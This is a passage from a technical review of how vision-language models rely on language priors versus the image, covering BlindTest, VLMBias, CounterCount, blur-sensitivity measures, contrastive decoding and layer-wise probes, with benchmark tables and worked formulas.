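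That conclusion is well supported for these two models and these two tasks, but the probes had a big advantage because they learned from thousands of solved examples of a single task, whereas the models had to answer without any. A probe can also find a pattern that the backbone never learned to use. The features contain the answer, but one simple rule doesn't extract it equally well at every distance. A probe trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped also worked for more widely spaced circles, but one trained on the wider spacings did much worse on the close ones. For lines, accuracy fell by 24% in one comparison when a probe trained on close pairs was tested on distant ones, and by 39% when the training and test distances were swapped.

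The researchers argue that if the encoders of these small models keep enough detail, those of larger and commercial models probably do too. The argument is strong for the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision because it has the same encoder as the small version. It still scored only about 45% on line crossings. On circled letters it scored 38.14%, compared with 6.25% for the small model, and that difference must arise after the shared encoder. For GPT-4o or Gemini, the argument is only an educated guess, because outsiders can't examine their encoders. The probes also did not test the other five tasks, including the subway maps, where a model has to follow a path through many turns.

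Evidence that models answer from habit comes mainly from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It answered "five" for pictures of six to nine circles in 383 of 384 cases (99.74%), and it got every picture with five circles right. It answered "five" for only 10.94% of the pictures with six to nine pentagons, which supports the researchers' explanation that the model associated the circles with the five-ring Olympic logo. The answer wasn't copied from the prompt, because one wording contained no example and the other used "3". Moving the circles apart raised accuracy from 20% to between 47% and 62%, so the habit weakened but the model still counted badly.

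This habit isn't quite a language prior, because the question alone doesn't suggest five. The model has to process the picture well enough to detect its resemblance to the Olympic rings, and then gives the answer that would be right for the rings. Testing with blank images would not reveal this failure, since it depends on the image influencing the answer.

A total alone shows little about which shapes a model missed. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) has GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 list every shape in a picture, with the coordinates of its centre, before giving totals. A researcher can then check whether the model overlooked a shape, invented one, or found them all but miscounted them.

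### Are the models "blind"?

The first version of the paper compared the models' vision, at worst, to "an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". The software developer Simon Willison (2024) found the failures interesting but thought they didn't justify this conclusion. In *Vision language models are blind*, a blog post named after the paper, he argued that failing some geometry tasks doesn't make vision models blind in general, just as trouble counting the letters in a word doesn't make language models useless.

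The case for calling these models "blind" is that BlindTest removes the help they get from text and memory on other tasks. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues designed its tasks to require almost no knowledge or reasoning, and they say a five-year-old could solve them. They argue that a model that fails these tasks will probably also struggle with street maps, sheet music and crowded scenes.

Willison's side of this argument is stronger. A blind model would have averaged about 24%, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.84% and counted well-separated circles perfectly. Eyesight is also a poor metaphor, because the probes suggest that the "eyes" of at least two models worked well enough and the errors arose later. But "educated guesses" fairly describes how Gemini 1.5 Pro counted circles. The final version of the paper keeps its title but drops the comparison with a blind person from the abstract.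 Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues left "blind" out of the title of their shorter paper about the causes, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of BlindTest. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen2.5-VL, published scores of 96.7% to 97.0% for three Qwen3.5 models in February 2026. The table also includes BabyVision, a newer set of 388 questions about basic visual skills, such as spotting small differences and following a line. Adults score about 94% on it. "With code" means the model could use a tool the team calls "CI", presumably a code interpreter, to run programs on the image.

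| Model | BlindTest | BabyVision | BabyVision with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8 | 20.9 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.5 | 18.6 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.5 | 22.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | – | 28.9 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 65.7 | 85.6 |

Qwen3.5-27B gets almost every BlindTest question right but about two thirds of BabyVision wrong, so a model can solve BlindTest and still fail other elementary visual tasks. One possible reason is that models have trained on pictures like BlindTest's. The code that draws them is public, so any developer can generate as many training examples as they like. The line-crossing task also stops at two crossings. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) extends it to five to make it harder, with 200 pictures for each count.

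The 97% result does show that a model with a separate vision encoder can do well, because Qwen3.5 still has one. Results on BabyVision also suggest this. Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5 and has a language backbone of the same dimensions, yet the score without code rose from 34.8% to 65.7%. Better training probably accounts for most of the gain.

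Some counting is largely solved as well. Qwen3.5-27B scored 97.8% on CountBench, which tests counting objects in photographs. In *SPHINX* (2025), GPT-5 beat people by 76% to 55.2% at counting all the shapes in a figure, including larger shapes made of smaller ones. The people had to keep count without taking notes, which was probably harder for them than seeing the shapes. GPT-5's mistakes, by contrast, often came from misreading the figure, even though its reasoning was correct. In one case, it would have reached the right total if it hadn't mistaken four rows for five.

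Models are still unreliable at harder counting. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports results on a five-part counting test, apparently with 40 pictures in each part. Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact number for 75% of the pictures in its best parts and 20% in its worst, where it was off by 6.2 on average. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 60% to 5%. Models also still miscount in edited versions of familiar images. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 60.3% on VLMBias, a test that uses such images.

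The failures that made BlindTest famous have mostly disappeared, at least in the best models. Models still struggle to count exactly in harder pictures, and most of the models in the table do far worse than adults on a range of basic visual skills.

### Cropping, marking and running code

Developers have also given models tools for working on the image. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models since retired from ChatGPT, could crop, zoom and rotate a picture while they reasoned. Unlike the written reasoning that failed in 2024, these tools give the model new views of the picture. OpenAI reported large gains on perception tests and a record score on BlindTest, but warned that the models still made basic perception mistakes, which could lead to wrong answers even when they used the tools properly.

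Tools don't help every model. *Give the Model a Finger* tested Qwen3-VL-32B with several tools on what seem to be 143 pictures. Without tools, the model counted correctly in 32.2% of the pictures and was off by 6.1 on average. With only a cropping tool, its accuracy fell to 25.2%. Placing numbered tags on the objects raised accuracy to 35.7%, or about five more pictures than without tools, but the average error grew to 23.3. A crop shows more detail, but the model then has to keep track of which objects it has already counted, and it can lose track of its tags in the same way.

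Code made a larger difference on BabyVision, adding about 10 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 20 for Qwen3.8-27B. These gains help anyone who needs the right answer, but they are weaker evidence of better vision. A cropped picture goes back through the vision encoder, whereas a program can work on the pixels directly. To count line crossings, for example, a program could look for places where blue pixels meet red ones. The model would need to know only that the picture contains a blue line and a red line, which it can learn from the question.

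## What happens when the image contradicts what is usual

Two random lines have no usual number of crossings, so BlindTest reveals little about how much a model relies on language priors rather than the image. Conflict tests measure this with counterfactual images, which researchers have edited so that the correct answer differs from the usual one.

Testing a model on images that contradict what is usual gives stronger evidence of whether it uses the image than removing the image does. A model that says an ordinary dog has four legs may or may not have used the picture, but one that answers "five" for a five-legged dog almost certainly did.

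### A shoe with four stripes

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took a picture of a shoe with the Adidas logo, which has three stripes, and added a fourth. They then asked how many white stripes the logo had. There are four possible outcomes:

- The model answers "four". The image outweighed the expectation.
- The model answers "three". The expectation won.
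- The model gives another number, such as five. It probably tried to count and made a mistake.
- The model gives no usable number, for example because it declines or hedges.

All five models tested counted three stripes correctly in the original picture. With a fourth stripe added, OpenAI's o3 answered "four" and the others still answered "three".

An answer of "three" shows that the expectation won, but not how much visual evidence it had to beat. Bayes' rule helps to separate the two. With $x$ for the question and $v$ for the image, as before,

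$$\frac{p(4 \mid x, v)}{p(3 \mid x, v)} = \frac{p(4 \mid x)}{p(3 \mid x)} \times \frac{p(v \mid 4, x)}{p(v \mid 3, x)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior expectation, and the second is how much better the image fits four stripes than three. If a model considers three stripes 99 times as likely as four before it uses the image, the image has to fit four more than 99 times as well as three for it to answer four. A sharp picture should easily meet that threshold, but the difference in fit may be too small if the model represents the stripes imprecisely. Models don't necessarily calculate anything like this, but the formula shows how a strong prior and a slight misperception can together produce the usual answer.

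Some tests first try to rule out misperception. *VLind-Bench* (2024) shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword and asks whether she is holding a sword and whether she is holding a torch. It attributes a failure to the prior only if the model has already passed separate checks of perception and common sense. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks for either the colour in the picture or the usual colour. It analyses only the pictures for which a model gets both answers right, which shows that the model has both available.

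Researchers designing a conflict test also need to know the model's priors. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for assuming that all models share the same priors. Vo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing each model on unedited pictures first.

### VLMBias

The VLMBias benchmark has 1,392 images, counting each picture at three sizes. The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Most questions ask for a count without naming the subject, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that gave the usual answer instead, averaged over the five models.

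| Family | Images | Edit | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | 207 | A changed element, such as an extra stripe | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | 120 | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 144 | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | 84 | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
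| Optical illusions | 396 | Half changed so that the textbook answer is wrong | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | 168 | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average | | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

All five models scored 100% on 66 unedited pictures but averaged 17.05% on the benchmark, where about 91% of their errors matched the usual answer.

The illusions distort both averages. Their questions are yes/no, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and half of the pictures are unedited. The 49.05% also seems to include wrong answers to unedited illusions, and those answers contradict the textbook answer. Without the illusions, the models were right 11.4% of the time, and about 90% of their errors matched the usual answer. The patterned grids don't test outside knowledge, because the expected number comes from the surrounding cells.

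Newer models do better, though unevenly. GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, with 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about twice as high.

To find out what triggers the usual answer, Vo and colleagues removed familiar context by cropping animals to their legs, cutting logos out of their surroundings, and redrawing flags and boards to look less familiar. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%, so nearly half of the lost usual answers became other wrong answers. Cropping may also have made the legs easier to see, so hiding the rest of the animal may not explain the whole gain.

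When the researchers wrote the subject's name above the picture ("Adidas", for instance), every model's accuracy fell. The drop ranged from 2.67 points for GPT-4.1 to 6.56 for o4-mini. Putting the name in the question instead lowered accuracy by 2.41 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.09 for o4-mini. More than half of o4-mini's loss came from the chess pieces, where its score fell from 44.10% to 15.62%.

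However, a model can give the usual answer even when the question doesn't name the object. In *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of the same kind, replacing a specific name such as "parrot" with "animal" hardly changed the results. The models evidently recognized the parrot from the picture and then gave the number of legs parrots usually have. As with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Olympic rings, the expectation came at least partly from recognizing what was pictured.

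### Are the models just bad at counting?

Several results suggest that poor vision contributes to the errors. The five models averaged 17.57% accuracy on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which are much smaller in the picture. Counting the lines on a Go board is hard whether or not someone has added one. Because most VLMBias edits change a count by one, a model that miscounts by one will often give the usual number by accident.

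But such accidents can't explain most of the errors. If models were off by one equally often in each direction, about half of their errors would match the usual answer, but 90% did. The edits are also easy to notice. Sixteen people who saw each animal for two seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.75% of the edited pictures. The models did badly even when they didn't have to give a number. Shown an original animal and its edited version side by side, they correctly said the leg counts differed only 11.76% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

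CounterCount is the best evidence on this question because it keeps most counts small and often changes them by more than one. It has 554 pairs of ordinary and edited images, and the edited ones include a giraffe with five heads and a car with six wheels. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning turned off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. The majority answers of groups of 25 people were right for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the edited ones.

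Each question had four options: the correct number, the usual number and two others. The usual number accounted for 77% of errors, whereas it would have accounted for a third if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Counting difficulty still affects accuracy. On the edited images, accuracy fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would spread the wrong answers over different numbers, but this assumes the model has no prior. If a model can't tell whether a spider in an image has six or seven legs, its prior can lead it to answer eight, so poor counting and a strong prior can both contribute to the same error.

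How often models gave the usual number also depended on the type of edit. They did so for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, but only 22–36% of those with parts added. Unlike an extra tail, a missing leg leaves only a gap in the image, which the model may fill from what it learned in training.

The two studies found different effects of model size. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL gave the usual answer more often than the 7-billion version (67.94% against 52.56%), and they suspect that models with more knowledge are more biased. In CounterCount, larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, with Gemma-3 as the exception. CounterCount covers more families and newer models, so its results probably apply better to current models.

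### When neither the text nor the image helps much

Models can also make poor use of an image when the text offers no easy answer. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* tests this with 540 images from 21 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. It based one on the benchmark's original question, one on a set of simpler questions about the image, and one on both. It wrote the fourth from the image alone, with instructions to make it extremely challenging and impossible to answer from text.

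Without the images, six open models scored about 1% to 9% on every type of question, including the originals. The table shows their percent accuracy on the original questions and on those written from the image alone.

| Model | Original, no image | Original, with image | From image alone, no image | From image alone, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7 | 69.3 | 3.9 | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 6.7 | 50.2 | 3.7 | 15.9 |
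| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 7.0 | 47.2 | 2.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 5.6 | 45.7 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 5.4 | 39.8 | 2.6 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5.2 | 49.8 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

Phi-4 could answer almost none of the hardest questions without the image, and adding the image raised its accuracy by only seven points. Low accuracy without images therefore shows that the questions require them, but not that a model uses them well.

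Blaming these failures on language priors, as the paper does, is a stretch. The new questions are supposed to differ from the originals only in phrasing, but they ask for different and harder things. On a difficulty scale of 1 to 5, Claude rated the originals about 2.5 and the hardest type of new question 4.07. The paper also doesn't separate wrong answers that match what is usual from those that don't, so a failure could come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning. Even the model that wrote the questions struggled with the hardest type, and human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers.

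The scores of the stronger models are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 31.6% on the hardest questions in the main results, but its category scores imply a total of about 48%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the main results give 42.0%, while the category scores again imply about 48%. The category scores match the totals for the other five open models, which made little use of the images.

Models answered more accurately when the researchers gave them worked examples. For a question based on simpler questions, for instance, the examples were those simpler questions with their answers. Averaged over eleven models, the matching kind of example added 8.0 points for questions based on the original one, 18.0 for those based on simpler questions, and 18.5 for those based on both. The researchers concluded that the models had lacked "grounding", a connection to what the image shows. But the examples contain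 facts about the same image, so a model could combine them without looking at it. Repeating the experiment without the images would show how much of the gain depends on vision.

### Telling models to look carefully

Attempts to fix the problem also test explanations of it. If a model can detect the fourth stripe but answers without checking for it, an instruction to look carefully should help a lot.

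Such instructions help only a little. Average accuracy on VLMBias rose by 1.87 points when Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible. Asking models to double-check their answers added 2.70 points. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. This raised accuracy on edited images from 49.5% to 53.8%, with little effect on ordinary ones. Letting four open models reason before answering added a similar 3.8 points.

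In a test with a stronger hint, Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a four-legged animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and then told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. o4-mini's share of usual answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. At least for this model, the prior had masked a second problem, since it usually miscounted the legs even when it didn't give the usual answer.

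GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, but the gain may not come from better counting. The unusual animal in the example has five legs, and so do 68 of the 91 animals in the test. A model that always repeated the example's answer, "five", would score 75% without counting.

### Giving models a closer view

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave models crops and zoomed views of the edited part of the image, which should help if small details are the problem. Its questions state the usual fact openly, which makes the test harsher than VLMBias. The questions are also harder in general, since GPT-5 scored only 78.3% on the unedited images.

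On the edited images, crops raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points from 46.7%, and zoomed views raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8 points from 46.6%. For six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. On counting questions, even the better view lowered average accuracy across all models by 3.1 points. The researchers chose where to crop, so a model that had to find the right spot itself would probably gain less. They tested these views only on edited images, so it is unclear whether the views reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

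Vo and colleagues let o4-mini use ChatGPT's image tools. Its accuracy on the same pictures rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because it used the tools for just 29.66% of the questions. It was right about half the time when it used them, but it may have chosen questions that suited the tools.

Models trained to point at objects did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, a small open model, lists the coordinates of each leg it finds, and the researchers counted the coordinates. This method scored 74.36% on animals, compared with an average of 2.12% for the five large models. Since the model never has to produce a number, its knowledge of how many legs a dog has has less chance to interfere. But Moondream scored only 1.79% on game boards and 0% on patterned grids, so the method doesn't work for every type of image.

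### Training models to depend on the image

Counterfactual training pairs apply VQA v2's idea to edited images. A model receives the same question with an ordinary image and an edited one, and the correct answers differ, so attending to the edited detail lowers the loss. VQA v2's pairs only slightly increased a model's reliance on the image. Zhou and colleagues also include fine-tuning in their layer-by-layer analysis of VLMBias pairs. A model trained on many images of five-legged dogs may overcorrect and start reporting extra legs on ordinary dogs, so a fair test has to include both ordinary and edited images.

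*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* reports a related approach that doesn't use pairs. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. Most of the reward was for correct answers, and the rest was for proper formatting. The questions are nearly impossible to answer from the text alone, so the model had to use the image to earn the reward for correct answers.

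After training, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 21.5% to 39.3% on 100 held-out images. The team trained a separate version of the model for each of four question types and tested all four versions on 200 questions from other sources, mostly ordinary benchmarks. The original model scored 40.9%, and the trained versions scored between 48.6% and 58.4%, so there was no sign of an overall loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

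The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, so better features can't explain the gains. The backbone may have learned to make more use of the same features. It may also have become better at reasoning or at stating its answer in the expected format. According to the paper, formatting could account for part of the gain on the held-out images.

### Subtracting the prior

Another family of remedies leaves the model unchanged and corrects its predictions as it writes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (2024) measures reliance on language priors by comparing the next-token distributions with and without the image. If the two are nearly the same, the image is contributing little. Contrastive decoding uses this difference to choose the next token. A common form gives each candidate $y$ the score

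$$(1+\alpha)\log p(y \mid x, v) - \alpha \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that without the image a model gives "three" a probability of 0.95 and "four" 0.02. With the four-striped shoe, the probabilities change to 0.60 and 0.35. The model would still say "three", although the image has made "four" far more likely than before. With $\alpha = 1$, the score favours "four" by about 16 to 1.

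The same correction can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the photograph is blurry and shows an ordinary shoe, and the model gives "three" 0.80 and "four" 0.15. The score now favours "four" by about 1.7 to 1, so the model gets an easy question wrong. By Bayes' rule, if the model already combines the prior and the image correctly, contrastive decoding counts the prior once and the evidence from the image $1+\alpha$ times. The extra weight on the image helps only if the model gives it too little to begin with.

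Recent versions of contrastive decoding try to reduce the errors that suppressing language priors can cause. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) compares the model's prediction for the image with its prediction for a very different image, instead of its prediction for no image. It keeps the priors that a model needs to write fluent sentences and suppresses only those it classifies as harmful, which mostly affect words for objects, attributes and relationships. *NoLan* (2026) adjusts the amount of suppression dynamically.

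Subtracting the prediction a model makes without the image doesn't remove an expectation that comes from recognizing the subject. For "How many legs does this animal have?", the prediction without an image is probably "four". If the picture shows a three-legged parrot and the model answers "two" because parrots usually have two legs, the subtraction lowers the score for "four" instead of "two". Subtracting the prediction for a very different image has the same drawback.

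Alzahrani and colleagues intervened more directly by increasing the attention that 14 open models gave to the parts they had to count. This added 3.3 points on edited images. Even this gain is probably overstated, because they tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model.

### When the usual answer is useful

Answering from language priors makes models more accurate on ordinary images. In CounterCount, accuracy fell sharply on edited images as the correct number rose, but not on ordinary ones. A model that can't reliably count eight legs can still give the right number for an ordinary spider by relying on the usual answer.

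People do something similar when they see an image only briefly. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an animal for 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly in 93.33% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the edited ones, and gave the usual answer for about a third of the edited ones. With two seconds to look, participants gave the usual answer for only 5%. By Bayes' rule, expectation should determine the answer when a view is blurred or brief, because such a view fits three stripes about as well as four.

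Knowledge from text also helps models learn to see. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) finds that language models learn a good deal about the visual world from text alone, so they need relatively little image data to acquire visual abilities. The reasoning skills they learn from text carry over to images, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and later training on images. *Seeing is Believing* cites a similar division, in which priors help with high-level reasoning but often mislead models when a question depends on a visual detail.

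A model that never used its priors would therefore be worse at many ordinary tasks. The models in these tests go wrong by giving the usual answer even when the picture is clear. Researchers could test this by blurring both pictures of a pair in steps. A model that balances its priors against the image well should answer "four" for the sharp picture of the four-striped shoe and move towards "three" only as the stripes become hard to tell apart.

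## Where visual information stops affecting the answer inside the model

Researchers can blur a whole picture to test whether a model uses it at all, or blur only the part a question asks about to test whether the model uses that part. For example, if the question is whether there is a spoon on the table, they can blur the spoon, leave the table sharp, and measure how much the model's prediction changes.

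### Blurring only the relevant part

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, automated this test for six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Software picks out the main noun phrase in the question, finds the matching object in the picture and traces its outline. Zhang blurs the outlined region and compares the model's next-token distributions for the sharp picture $v$ and the blurred picture $v'$, keeping the question $x$ the same. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

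$$\text{VSI} = \sum_y p(y \mid x, v)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid x, v)}{p(y \mid x, v')}$$

The index is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang calls a sample (one question with its picture) insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. If blurring the spoon changes this to 90% and 10%, the VSI is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.017,$$

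so the sample counts as insensitive. A change to 60% and 40% gives about 0.33, well above the cutoff, although the model still answers "yes". The cutoff itself corresponds to a change to about 85% and 15%.

The index changes less when a model starts out almost certain. If the probability of "yes" falls from 99.9% to 95%, the VSI is about 0.046 and the sample still counts as insensitive, even though the odds of "yes" have dropped from 999:1 to 19:1. The blur may therefore have weakened the evidence considerably in some of the samples below the cutoff.

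Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive. The share was usually lowest on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in a photograph, and highest on HallusionBench, which includes many charts and diagrams. Zhang also compared the two kinds of blur on 200 samples with Qwen3-VL-8B. Blurring the whole image left only 6.0% of samples insensitive, so this model clearly uses images. But when only the region that the software had picked out as relevant was blurred, 41.5% were insensitive, meaning the model's prediction hardly depended on that region.

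The blurred region isn't always relevant to the question. About half of POPE's questions ask about objects that are not in the photograph, yet the software found a region to blur for more than 97% of all POPE questions. For many absent objects it must have outlined something else, and blurring that shouldn't change a correct "no". Separate results for present and absent objects would show how many of the insensitive samples this explains.

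Low sensitivity also isn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a benchmark of small visual differences, the error rate was instead higher among the most sensitive samples (25.0%) than among the least sensitive (15.0%).

### What the encoder registers

To test whether answers stay the same because the vision encoder barely captures the blur, Zhang trained linear probes to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones using features from each model's own encoder. On 83 samples for which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed on only 2–11% of the same samples.

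The encoders therefore kept some trace of the blur, but it rarely affected the answer. Zhang measures this gap by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives 0.66 to 0.71 for every model. However, a probe that had learned nothing would still be right half the time, so the gap would be 0.50 even if the encoder had lost all trace of the blur and no answer changed. Small changes were also likely because Zhang chose samples that one of the six models had barely responded to, and the models tend to be insensitive to the same samples.

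The probes did better on a matched set of sensitive samples, with 86–91% accuracy. The blur apparently changed the encoder's features less on the insensitive samples, perhaps because the blurred regions were smaller or had little detail. So part of the difference in the models' sensitivity may begin in the encoder.

A probe can detect blur from the loss of sharp edges without any information about whether the blurred object is a spoon or a fork. The model may also be right to keep its answer when the image is blurred, because a blurred car on a road still looks like a car. Stronger evidence requires an image edit that changes the correct answer and a probe that can read the new answer from the model's internal numbers.

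### Answers that survive heavy blur

Zhou and colleagues tested three open models on twelve benchmarks. They blurred whole pictures in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every step. On average, 32.2% of answers were unchanged for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Comparing only the sharpest and blurriest pictures would have given 49.2%, 45.2% and 57.6%, because some answers changed and later changed back.

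LLaVA's accuracy also fell the least, by 12.4 points compared with 22.8 and 28.4 for the two Qwen models. But LLaVA was the least accurate of the three on sharp pictures, so its smaller drop may reflect how little it uses the picture rather than robustness.

Zhou and colleagues' most striking example is RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but about half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. The researchers take this as a sign that models can earn credit on the benchmark for answers that don't change when visual detail is lost.

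A model that used every picture properly could produce nearly the same figures if it answered "no" whenever it couldn't find the object. Under the heaviest blur it would answer "no" to everything, so its overall accuracy would drop to about 50%. Its unchanged answers would be those that were "no" from the start, which would make up about half of the total and be as accurate as its "no" answers on sharp pictures. Counting unchanged "yes" and "no" answers separately would help to distinguish this reasonable default from insensitivity to the picture.

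The same explanation doesn't work for open questions with a familiar answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating, and it answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was grains. Its explanations shifted from describing the picture to describing what cows usually eat.

### Removing tokens and replacing objects

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed visual information after the encoder had processed it. They deleted image tokens at random before the backbone received them and tested the models on POPE. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them. (The paper's formula makes 75% the share of tokens kept, but the text and a figure caption describe it as the share removed.)

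This is weaker evidence that the models don't use the image than it sounds. Each patch's features depend on the patches around it, so deleting a token doesn't remove all the model's information about that part of the picture. A few tokens may also be enough to tell whether a photograph contains a car. When the researchers removed the image entirely, accuracy on POPE fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, which is about chance. When they blacked out three quarters of the image, accuracy was still 76–81%.

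They then edited the objects themselves, using POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". In one version they painted the object black, following its outline. In another they covered the box around it, and in a third they had Gemini 3 replace the object with an unrelated one. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for the six models with results for all three edits.

| Model | Original | Object painted black | Box painted black | Object replaced |
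|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Answering "yes" after either of the first two edits isn't clearly wrong. An object painted black keeps its silhouette, and a person who sees a black rectangle over a baseball player's hand might reasonably guess that it hides a glove. Replacement is a fairer test because the picture shows something else in the object's place. Every model still answered "yes" at least 27% of the time. Some of these answers may be right, since a photograph with two chairs still contains a chair after the edit replaces one. But leftover objects can't explain why LLaVA answered "yes" more than twice as often as Qwen3-VL-4B.

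Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin, $\ln p(\text{yes}) - \ln p(\text{no})$, which can change even when the answer doesn't. If a model's probability of "yes" drops from 99% to 70%, for example, its margin falls from about 4.6 to 0.8. The margins fell when the researchers hid or replaced the object, but mostly stayed higher than with no image. The models were responding to both the object and the rest of the scene, and the scene was often enough to keep the answer at "yes".

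When the models could answer "unknown", Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 81% of pictures mixed with heavy noise and Gemma-3-12B for 78%, but neither did so when there was no picture. LLaVA never answered "unknown".

### Following a count through the layers

Zhou and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find where a visual detail stops affecting the answer. The model's backbone has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. They used 197 matched pairs from VLMBias, each made up of an ordinary picture and an edited one, with the same counting question for both. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it was right about the ordinary picture, it gave the same answer for the edited one. Rephrasing the question as a command, such as "Count the legs of this animal", made little difference, and the model still kept 120 of 132 answers.

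The researchers first checked whether the model represented the correct count anywhere. For each layer, they trained a separate probe, which was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. Each probe used the model's internal numbers at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer, to predict a count from 1 to 9. They trained the probes on 19,753 photographs in which the model had counted the objects correctly. The photographs came from another dataset, so the probes could not have memorised the edited animals and logos.

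When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual count for an edited picture, probes often detected the correct count in its middle layers. In 49.8% of these failures, a middle-layer probe that was generally over 90% accurate assigned the correct count a probability above 50%. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the usual count.

In about half of the cases where the smaller model answered wrongly, a trained classifier could still recover the right number from its layers. This comes much closer to showing that the model held the answer than detecting a blur does. However, a probe on any of several layers could meet the threshold, which makes a chance success more likely. Running the same search on the unedited pictures would show how often the probes find an extra leg that isn't there.

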